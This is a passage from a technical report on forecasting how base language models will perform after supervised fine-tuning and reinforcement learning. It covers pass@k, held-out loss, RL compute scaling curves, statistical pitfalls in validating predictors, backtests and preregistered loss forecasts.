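Qi and colleagues also looked for a way to judge fine-tuned models on tasks without answer keys. They used a separate 8-billion-parameter model, trained to rate answers, to score each model's solutions. On most tasks, these ratings correlated with accuracy at about 0.62 to 0.84, and the researchers consider them a better guide than the loss on held-out text. However, all the models compared came from the same base model, so the comparison tested only whether the ratings could distinguish good post-training from bad. A laboratory choosing between base models would have to check the ratings again.

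In another experiment, relevant to any trial that starts from an unfinished run, the researchers compared two models that had each seen 40 billion tokens. One had finished training, with its learning rate fully lowered by the end. The other was a checkpoint taken partway through a 160-billion-token run, when the learning rate was still high. The two base models had almost equal average scores, 49.4% and 49.1%. After the same SFT, the finished model solved 18.0% of the easiest competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the unfinished one solved 9.4%.

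Short fine-tuning trials on unfinished checkpoints can badly understate how well the model would perform if training were brought to an end there. The checkpoints of 801-30B are comparable with each other because the team kept the learning rate constant over that part of the run. To compare an unfinished run with a finished model, a laboratory should first branch off from the run and lower the learning rate to zero, as Ettinger and colleagues did with their 7-billion-parameter model, and only then fine-tune.

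## What predicts how much reinforcement learning will add?

In RL a model has to produce good answers itself, whereas in SFT the laboratory supplies them. The effect of RL therefore depends on how often a model already succeeds, so RL can change the order of the candidates again.

### Learning from successes

Most studies of this question use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, often 16, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns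 nothing from the group.

A model that solves a problem with probability p produces a useful group of N attempts, meaning one with both successes and failures, with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N.

| Chance of success per attempt | Useful groups of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 15% |

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested how many successes a run needs to learn a behavior. They trained small models on text games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the key never works, and the player should switch to another tool after a few failures. Before any RL, they used each base model to predict how many groups of attempts in the run would include one that switches and wins. When the predicted number was about 10, one run in ten learned to switch.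 At 35, half the runs did, and at 80, nine in ten did.

The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts. With 102,400 attempts divided into groups of 256, only 1 of 10 runs learned to switch, compared with 9 of 10 for groups of 4 or 16. Where the base model switched too rarely, none of 90 runs learned to switch, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much RL, almost exactly as the count predicted. An RL run may therefore fail only because it was too short.

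The threshold of 35 groups applies only to this game and training recipe, and the largest model had 85 million parameters. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine tested rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. Near the threshold, which runs succeeded was down to chance, so a laboratory that runs one short RL trial per candidate could easily pick the wrong one.

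### Pass@k

Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, measures whether a model has successes for RL to reinforce. Evaluators usually sample more than k answers and calculate what a random selection of k would contain. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that all k selected answers are wrong. The evaluator then averages the result over all problems.

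Here are two invented base models that each gave 256 answers to four problems.

| Problem | Model A, correct | Model A, pass@64 | Model B, correct | Model B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 100% | 104 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 16 | 99% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 83% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 44% |
| Average | | 25% | | 81% |

For model B's last problem, the formula gives 1 − (192 × 191)/(256 × 255), or 0.44. Both models gave 128 correct answers out of 1,024, so an ordinary benchmark would give both the same score, a pass@1 of 12.5%. But RL can reinforce successes on all four problems with model B and on only one with model A. Even on the fourth problem, about one in eight of model B's groups of 16 answers would contain a success. Model A could still improve on the other three problems if what it learned from the first carried over.

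### Does RL create abilities or sharpen existing ones?

If RL only makes a model's existing successes more frequent, the base model's pass@k at a large k is roughly a ceiling for its pass@1 after RL. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that had gone through RL on mathematics. The RL versions scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at k = 128.

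A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and this becomes common when it makes many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved. The base models also assigned reasonably high probability to the RL versions' solutions. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions did let a model solve new problems.

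In other experiments, RL extended the range of problems a model could solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. The researchers suggest that this explains the dispute, because base models have already seen a lot of text resembling the standard mathematics and programming tests.

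The same study shows that RL may need little prior exposure. When the researchers set the problems in an unfamiliar kind of story, RL failed if that kind of story made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data. At 1%, RL worked even for problems with 20 operations, although the pre-training examples with that kind of story included only the simplest problems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes with larger models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, which the Qwen model rarely solved before RL, its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming test.

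Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 solutions per question before and after RL. The average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the solutions after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 solutions. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

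The two sides disagree more about what counts as a new ability than about prediction. On either view, RL has little to learn from if a model almost never succeeds. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a version of this for rewards that depend only on the final answer. In the worst case, any post-training algorithm may need exponentially many scored attempts to improve much on the base model. In practice, the two views differ on how a laboratory should interpret a high pass@k. If Yue and colleagues are right, it is an upper limit on what RL can achieve, while the other results suggest that it may be only a starting point.

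### RL from successive checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested pass@k as a predictor by running RL from many checkpoints of one pre-training run. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They continued each RL run until it stopped helping, then measured pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

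RL worked surprisingly early in pre-training. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, at least when SFT used one solution per problem.

On both tests, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it. Bansal and colleagues call the relation "generally monotonically increasing" but give no correlation coefficient. They suggest that pass@k might be an indicator of whether RL will succeed that takes little compute to measure. But as with the checkpoints of 801-30B, the number of pre-training tokens might also have predicted the checkpoints' order after RL.

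There were also exceptions:

- Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some RL runs failed and others from the same checkpoint succeeded, depending on the random seed. In one such pair, the rewards during training looked nearly identical, although only one of the two models had improved much on GSM8K.
- RL helped less on MATH, where it remained behind SFT followed by RL.
- A model with 4 billion parameters started higher on MATH and ended higher, but it gained no more from RL than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the smaller model's pre-training increased the gain much more.

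The larger model's results show that pass@k can predict the final score without predicting the improvement from RL. The final score matters more for choosing between candidates, but the improvement matters when a laboratory is deciding whether to use its next block of compute for pre-training or RL.

The study offers another explanation for the dispute over sharpening. RL directly on a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suspect that SFT had already taught the model solutions to the same questions. Prior SFT can't fully explain the dispute, because Yue and colleagues also ran RL directly on base models in their mathematics experiments. They tested much larger values of k, and a gain at k = 32 could still become a loss at k = 256.

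Pre-training loss can predict results after RL too, at least within one training recipe. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games, then used SFT and RL to teach them chess puzzles. For a given amount of RL compute, models with lower pre-training loss had higher pass@1 after RL. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute also grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. The same pattern held for checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

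This supports the idea that a model with a lower loss is a better starting point for RL, which OpenAI's figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 could not show. But the chess models all learned from the same kind of game records, so the result does not help with choosing a data mixture.

### When a better SFT score leads to a worse result

Many laboratories run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning (RL), and start RL from the model that scores best after SFT. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that this model may not be the one that performs best after RL. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using over a million GPU-hours, and averaged their results on seven mathematics benchmarks.

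Repeating the same SFT examples was one cause. Mistral NeMo 12B's score before RL kept rising for up to four passes over its examples, but its score after RL stopped rising after two. SFT substantially raised Qwen3-4B's score before RL but lowered its score after RL. Training on the shortest solutions was another cause. The model learns these quickly because they resemble what it already writes, but it picks up less of the longer reasoning that RL could build on. Too much SFT probably also makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves fewer alternatives for RL to reinforce.

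Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. The first is the loss on held-out SFT examples. Models with a higher loss gained less from RL. This loss eventually rises when a model trains on the same examples too often, even while its benchmark score is still improving. The second predictor is pass@64, which they estimated from 256 answers per problem. Each table cell gives the rank correlation with the score after RL, followed by R², the share of the variation in those scores that the predictions explained.

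| What differed in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 / 0.29 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 / 0.58 | not used | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 / 0.73 | not used | 0.98 / 0.98 |

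The new predictors raised the rank correlation by 0.12 to 0.28 and R² by 0.25 to 0.50. The researchers did not use held-out loss to compare different choices of training examples, because it also depends on how closely those examples resemble the held-out ones. They calculated R² by fitting a straight line to half the models and predicting the scores of the other half. A laboratory that wants a predicted score therefore has to run RL on some candidates first, but it can rank candidates by pass@64 without running any RL.

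These results are stronger than those of Bansal and colleagues because the candidates were much more alike. But all the candidates in each row started from the same model, which its developer had already instruction-tuned. The experiment therefore shows how to choose between versions after SFT, and it may not apply to base models with different pre-training. The table also leaves out Qwen3, whose versions all scored similarly after RL, leaving little difference to predict.

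### How mid-training changes the response to RL

Two base models of the same size can respond very differently to identical RL. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same RL to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen improved on every kind of mathematics test they tried, while Llama barely improved and even got worse on GSM8K. Llama's answers typically began with an empty box for the result, then repeated themselves until they reached the 4,096-token limit.

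The team then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different collections of mathematical web pages. Models trained on FineMath-4plus and MegaMath-Web-Pro had fairly similar scores before RL, but RL improved the MegaMath-Web-Pro model greatly and the FineMath-4plus model only marginally. Adding long worked solutions to the mid-training data further raised scores after RL but also made RL unstable, with sudden drops in performance.

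In a longer experiment, checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had similar base scores, but the later one did better after RL. This may be partly because the learning rate was still falling at 70 billion tokens, as it was in the unfinished run that Qi and colleagues tested.

The final OctoThinker models shared 200 billion tokens of mid-training, then each trained on another 20 billion tokens with long solutions, short solutions or both. At 3 billion parameters, the version with long solutions had the lowest base average on the four main tests, at 23.5, compared with 25.5 for short solutions and 27.3 for both. After RL it was the best of the three and about level with Qwen2.5-3B, so a laboratory that chose by base score would have rejected the version that performed best after RL.

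Later work supports the importance of mid-training. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, splitting a fixed budget between mid-training and RL gave results 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using it all for RL. Laboratories should therefore measure pass@k after mid-training if they can, because an earlier measurement may poorly predict how the finished base model will respond to RL.

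### Does a short RL run forecast a long one?

A laboratory could also start RL on each candidate and extrapolate. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to the pass rate R after an amount C of RL compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The two invented runs below both start at 30% and have B = 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours.

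| GPU-hours | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 48% |
| 16,000 | 57% | 50% |

Someone who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours and compared scores would choose the second run. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals between real RL methods. For example, larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A curve fitted to the early part of a run can predict such a reversal if that part contains enough information about A.

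Their largest test used a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely forecast the pass rate at 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours forecast the result at 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so a smaller difference between candidates is weak evidence that one is better. These forecasts reach only two to three times as far as the data, much less than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. The researchers also had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run to get stable fits, which rules out trials that use very little compute.

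The ceiling also depends on the RL recipe. In one experiment, calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The result of a comparison between base models could therefore change when the laboratory improves its RL software.

Most short runs end well below the ceiling, A. Shen and colleagues therefore replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which does not require estimating A. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The two shapes were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while the run that also included programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for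 mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less so for programming and planning.

### From mathematics to agent tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, puzzles and short programs. An agent may need dozens of actions to repair software, and it often earns a reward only if the final result works. If each action succeeds independently with the same probability, overall success quickly becomes rare as the number of actions grows.

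| Steps | Success per step | Success on the whole task | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 4.2% | 94% |
| 30 | 80% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.003% | 0.2% |

These figures are too pessimistic for many tasks because real agents can notice and correct mistakes, but they still show why pass@k may stop working. On the 100-step task, a model with 90% success per step would succeed over nine times as often as one with 88%, but both would almost always score zero in 64 attempts. Each attempt can also take hours, which makes a large k expensive.

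The mechanism should carry over to agent tasks, since an algorithm that compares attempts at the same task learns nothing when they all fail. The chess puzzles of Shen and colleagues come closest to an agent task, because the model has to find a whole series of moves and gets no reward if any of them is wrong. The models solved the hardest of the five groups of puzzles so rarely that the researchers left it out of their overall scores. Kang and colleagues and Khatri and colleagues both leave agent tasks to future work, so their correlations and curves are at best a starting point for forecasting results on those tasks.

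A laboratory can make rare success easier to measure by scoring intermediate goals or using shorter versions of a task. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the probability of the rare winning action directly from the model instead of waiting for it to appear. This calculation works when the evaluator knows which action is right, but many software tasks have too many acceptable solutions to list.

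Developers are also changing what base models learn before RL begins. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), the pre-training lead at the model developer Arcee AI, describes how developers are adding records of agents at work to mid-training, and argues that they could add them to pre-training too. Training on these records can raise a model's success rate above zero before its first RL attempt. It also makes base models harder to compare, as the agent data in 801-30B's training did on SWE-bench Pro.

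## How can a laboratory check that an evaluation really predicts?

A laboratory that wants to rely on pass@64, bits per byte or a short fine-tuning trial has to check it on its own models, because the published correlations come from other recipes and often from very different candidates. The basic check is simple, but several common mistakes can make a useless measurement look predictive.

### The procedure

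For example, a laboratory can test in six steps whether pass@64 after mid-training predicts how well a model will repair software after RL.

1. Decide what to forecast: the benchmark, the post-training recipe, and whether the target is the final score or the improvement. Final scores are easier. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* compared signals available before post-training with the results of 18 runs on two small base models, one mathematics problem at a time. The best signals explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of that in gains.
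2. Collect models that have already gone through this recipe. They should differ from one another about as much as the candidates in the next decision will.
3. Compute the measurement on earlier or smaller versions of these models, with the same prompts and settings for all. Settle those settings before looking at the later results.
4. Hold out the models that most resemble the next one, usually the largest or the newest family, and fit everything on the rest. Marin fitted the scaling law for its Delphi models to the smaller runs and held out runs of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, with several random seeds.
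5. Compare the forecast with a trivial one that uses only loss, compute or the date. For the checkpoints of 801-30B, simply preferring the later checkpoint predicted the score after SFT better than the base score did.
6. Before the next run, write down a forecast, a range and a rule for scoring it, then score it whatever the outcome. The range should be wider than the one that standard software reports. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, simulated scaling data and found that the usual confidence intervals miss the true loss too often when the target needs more compute than the fitted runs.

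### Which statistic suits the decision?

To decide whether to launch a run, the laboratory needs to know the absolute error of its past forecasts. Suppose the run is worth its cost only if the model scores at least 60%, and the forecast is 63%. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the chance of falling short is under 1% when past forecasts missed by 1 point on average, and about one in three when they missed by 5 points. A rank correlation can't inform this decision, because there is only one candidate. The average can also hide a few large misses, so it is worth reporting the largest error too, as *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does for forecasts of mathematics loss at the end of a run.

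Decision accuracy is more suitable for choosing between data mixtures, but it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, even if the two mixtures are almost equally good. Regret avoids this because it is the difference in later score between the best mixture and the one the laboratory chose. Here are five invented mixtures, ranked by two measurements.

| Mixture | Later score | Rank by measurement X | Rank by measurement Y |
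|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 70.1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 70.0 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 69.9 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 62.0 | 5 | 1 |

X orders only 4 of the 10 pairs correctly, worse than guessing, but it leads the laboratory to choose D, with a regret of 0.3 points. Y orders 6 pairs correctly but leads it to choose E, with a regret of 8.2 points. If near-ties don't matter, X is much better than Y. Because regret depends on a single choice, it is noisy, so a laboratory should average it over many sets of candidates.

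A compromise is to count only pairs of models whose scores differ by some minimum margin. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) does this for BenchPress, a method that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has. On the median benchmark, BenchPress ordered 83.8% of all pairs correctly, 88.0% of those at least 2 points apart, and 92.1% of those at least 5 points apart.

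### Mistakes in choosing the models

A correlation across models of many sizes can disappear among models of the same size. Here are twelve invented models, four of each size, listed in the same order in both columns.

| Parameters | Early measurement | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20, 21, 22, 23 | 32, 34, 31, 33 |
| 7 billion | 40, 41, 42, 43 | 52, 54, 51, 53 |
| 30 billion | 60, 61, 62, 63 | 72, 74, 71, 73 |

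Across all twelve models, the rank correlation is 0.90 and the decision accuracy is 86%, but within each size they fall to exactly 0 and 50%. The measurement distinguishes large models from small ones, which the laboratory could do anyway, but it can't help the laboratory choose between four candidates with 30 billion parameters.

Statisticians call this problem range restriction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared two properties of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, in five models of different sizes. The correlation was 0.96 across the pooled models but averaged 0.01 within a single model. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks similarly depend on the range of models tested, because general ability rises with training compute and release date. *Train-before-test* and the study of 50 models of one size probably disagree about perplexity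 for much the same reason. The remedy is to calculate the statistic within each size and report it alongside the pooled one.

Counting related models as independent is another mistake. Suppose a laboratory has 20 models, five from each of four families, and models in the same family closely resemble each other. A standard formula for the effective number of independent models is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between models in the same family. If ρ = 0.9, the 20 models are equivalent to 20/4.6, or about four, independent models.

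If models are split at random, nearly every test model has a sibling in the training set, so a predictor can do well just by recognising the family. *PhyloLM* (2024), which infers how models are related and uses this to predict their benchmark scores, therefore left out one family at a time. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* likewise predicted each new run only from checkpoints of other families, and grouped runs that shared an ancestor.

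The number of models is often too small for a firm conclusion even when they are independent. The rank correlation of 0.44 for 801-30B came from ten checkpoints. To get an approximate 95% interval, convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which gives 0.47. The standard error of z for a rank correlation is about √(1.06/(n − 3)), or 0.39 for ten checkpoints, so z lies between −0.29 and 1.23. Converting back gives this interval:

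| Rank correlation | Number of models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 10 | −0.28 to 0.84 |
| 0.44 | 50 | 0.18 to 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 13 | 0.43 to 0.94 |

With ten checkpoints, the data are consistent with either a strong relation or none. The correlation for the 13 earlier checkpoints of 801-30B was 0.80, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the apparent decline to 0.44 could be chance. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training.

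### Noise in both measurements

Two runs of the same recipe end with different losses. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.008. With that much noise, if one candidate is really better by 0.005, a laboratory that trains each candidate once will pick the better one about 67% of the time. Training each candidate four times and averaging the losses raises that to about 81%. These models saw less than one token per parameter, so the noise in an ordinary proxy run may be different.

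Benchmark accuracy can vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds and found large differences in accuracy, which remained substantial when the data order was fixed. HellaSwag was one of the more stable tests. *PolyPythias* (2025) retrained five small models from Pythia, an open family made for research, to give ten runs of each. Most runs developed very consistently, but a few were outliers. A laboratory that tests each candidate data mixture with only one run could mistake an outlier for a bad mixture.

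Fine-tuning adds noise to evaluation scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the variance from the limited number of test questions. The usual error bar reflects only the variance from the questions. If the two variances add, an error bar that includes both should be √3, or about 1.7, times as wide.

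Noise in the large model's score also limits how accurate a forecast can appear. Heineman and colleagues forecast the scores of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 30 tests. Errors tended to be larger on tests where the model's score fluctuated more over the last 30 checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.65. If a forecast's error is smaller than these fluctuations, its accuracy is partly luck.

A laboratory can estimate the highest correlation that any early signal can be expected to have with each problem's average gain from post-training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* calls this limit the noise ceiling. The paper splits the post-training runs of one base model into two halves, averages each problem's gain within each half, and calculates the correlation r between the halves. The reliability of the average over all runs is then R = 2r/(1 + r), and the ceiling is √R. For example, if r is 0.68,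 R is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90. A signal with a correlation of 0.45 then explains 0.45²/0.81, or 25%, of the predictable variation.

The ceiling was about 0.9 for both base models, so randomness in RL alone doesn't explain why the early signals were weak. But the average gains on the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25 with each other, so a laboratory can't assume that a new base model will improve on the same problems as the last one.

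Forecasting gains introduces another problem, because every run's gain is calculated by subtracting the same estimate of the base model's score. If the base model scored low on a problem by chance, all the runs appear to have improved on it. When the study estimated the base score separately for the two sides of each comparison, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84.

### Choosing the best of many measurements

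If a laboratory tries enough measurements on the same models, one will fit by chance. If it tries 80 worthless measurements with independent errors on ten models, the best will typically have a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the later scores. With 50 models, this falls to about 0.34. Real measurements overlap, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it, as Patel and colleagues' 80 metrics for ranking reasoning models showed.

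The laboratory should choose the measurement on one group of models and report its accuracy on another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the benchmarks that best predict a model's scores on the others, and found five that do so with a median error of 3.93 points. They warn that this isn't a held-out result, because they used the same collection of scores to choose the five and to measure the error.

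### When post-training changes

A measurement can pass every check and then stop predicting well because the laboratory improves its post-training. Suppose base models A and B score 60 and 58. The old post-training recipe adds 10 points to both, so the base scores correctly predict that A will finish ahead. A new RL recipe adds 12 points to A and 16 to B, because B saw more worked reasoning in mid-training, and B finishes ahead by 74 to 72.

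Zhang and colleagues, who forecast post-trained scores from pre-training compute, also estimated the highest score that post-trained models with 13 billion parameters could reach at different times. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, this estimate rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the increase comes from better pre-training, since the estimate holds only the number of parameters constant. Still, a laboratory that had validated a forecast of mathematics scores on the early models would have had to refit it for the later ones.

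A laboratory can keep several old base models and apply each new post-training recipe to them. If the old measurement still ranks the models correctly, the laboratory can probably keep using it.

### Backtests

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the past, using only what was available at the time. In an early example, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* used training compute to forecast results on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Overall scores were moderately predictable. Scores on single tasks were less predictable, though the forecasts still beat both chance and simply predicting each task's average score.

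In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on 38 models. They divided the models into four groups by release date and tested each method on every group after the first, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups. Two methods predicted benchmark scores directly, from compute or from release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the scores. This measure was either Elo, a rating from a website where people compare two models' answers, or PC-1, the first principal component of benchmark scores, as in the work of Ruan and colleagues. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points for frontier models, meaning the best for their release date or compute.

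| Starting from | Directly | By way of Elo | By way of PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The trivial baselines are in the first column. The best method had about a third less error than using the release date alone, while going from compute to Elo was much less accurate than using compute directly. Few models were at the frontier, and some test periods covered only two months, so the differences between the better methods may not be real.

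Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo to forecast agent performance in January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks checked by people, they forecast 54% for models in a simple set-up and 87% for the best publicly known set-ups. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they forecast 55% and 66%. Anyone can now score these forecasts, because they gave a number and a date in advance. A fair test of the simple set-up forecasts requires running newer models in the same set-up, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

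The backtest gives only limited support to these forecasts because it covered six question-and-answer or instruction tests and no agent tasks. Nearly all the models also predated the shift to reasoning models, which the researchers warned could make progress faster than forecast. They expected agents to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, between August 2025 and May 2033, a range so wide that the forecast could hardly fail.

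### Predicting some benchmarks from others

BenchPress addresses a related problem, in which a laboratory has tested a finished model on a few benchmarks and wants to estimate the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible entries filled. They convert each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and put all benchmarks on a common scale. Their prediction is

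score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction

The correction comes from two hidden factors for each model and each benchmark. When the researchers withheld half of each test model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points.

In a stricter test, the method predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only the scores of models released earlier and a few of the new model's own. The median error was 9.20 points with 1 of the new model's scores, 4.83 with 5 and 2.57 with 10. Part of that decline occurs because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and 10 are known, the median includes 10 zeros, so only about a quarter of the 20 hidden scores have errors below it.

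GPT-5.5 was also asked to predict hidden scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when it saw the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 when it did not, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. GPT-5.5 may have done better with the names because it had memorised scores. A laboratory that forecasts with a language model should therefore hide the names, or test the model on results that appeared after its training.

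*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) calls the BenchPress collection "estimation-limited" because too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations between benchmarks reliably. A laboratory could use predicted scores to decide which tests to run, but it shouldn't count them as later results when it validates a measurement of base models.

### Forecasts before the run

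When researchers backtest a method, they can adjust it until it fits the known results. Publishing a forecast before the outcome is known prevents this, and also keeps failed forecasts from going unreported. Developers have published very few forecasts this way. OpenAI, for example, disclosed its forecast of GPT-4's loss only together with the result.

Marin has gone further by publishing forecasts in advance, as it did for the largest Delphi model. In spring 2026 it published another for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 before launch and that the run achieved a lower loss. Although a lower loss is better for the model, the difference still counts as an error in the forecast.

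Both of Marin's forecasts concern the loss of a single run. The Delphi forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss of 2.25, but 0.2% of that loss is about 0.005, which is as large as the gap between many pairs of similar candidates. Neither forecast tests whether a laboratory can predict which of several base models will be best after RL. To test that, a laboratory would have to publish its ranking first, then give every candidate, not just its top choice, the same post-training.

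## What is gained and lost by judging pre-training only by final benchmark scores?

Because so few forecasts are published in advance, a manager could reasonably distrust them all and judge each pre-training run by the finished model's benchmark scores. Outsiders usually have to do this because they can test only finished models.

### The case for final scores

Final scores are close to what users and managers care about. A customer who wants bugs fixed has no use for bits per byte, and a manager can set a budget based on how many bugs the model fixes. People who judge by final scores also don't need a theory of how a proxy relates to the target, or how a base model relates to its post-trained version.

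Final benchmark scores also include the effects of faults that appear only when a new data mixture, a new optimiser and hundreds of GPUs are combined in one long run. Hugging Face warns that promising results from small trials sometimes don't carry over to larger runs.

Final scores also let us compare laboratories, which loss does not, because each company measures loss on its own text. Epoch AI puts many developers' models on one scale and gives each an uncertainty range. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Such comparisons are still not perfectly even. For a chart of its own version of the index, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one, according to 机器之心.

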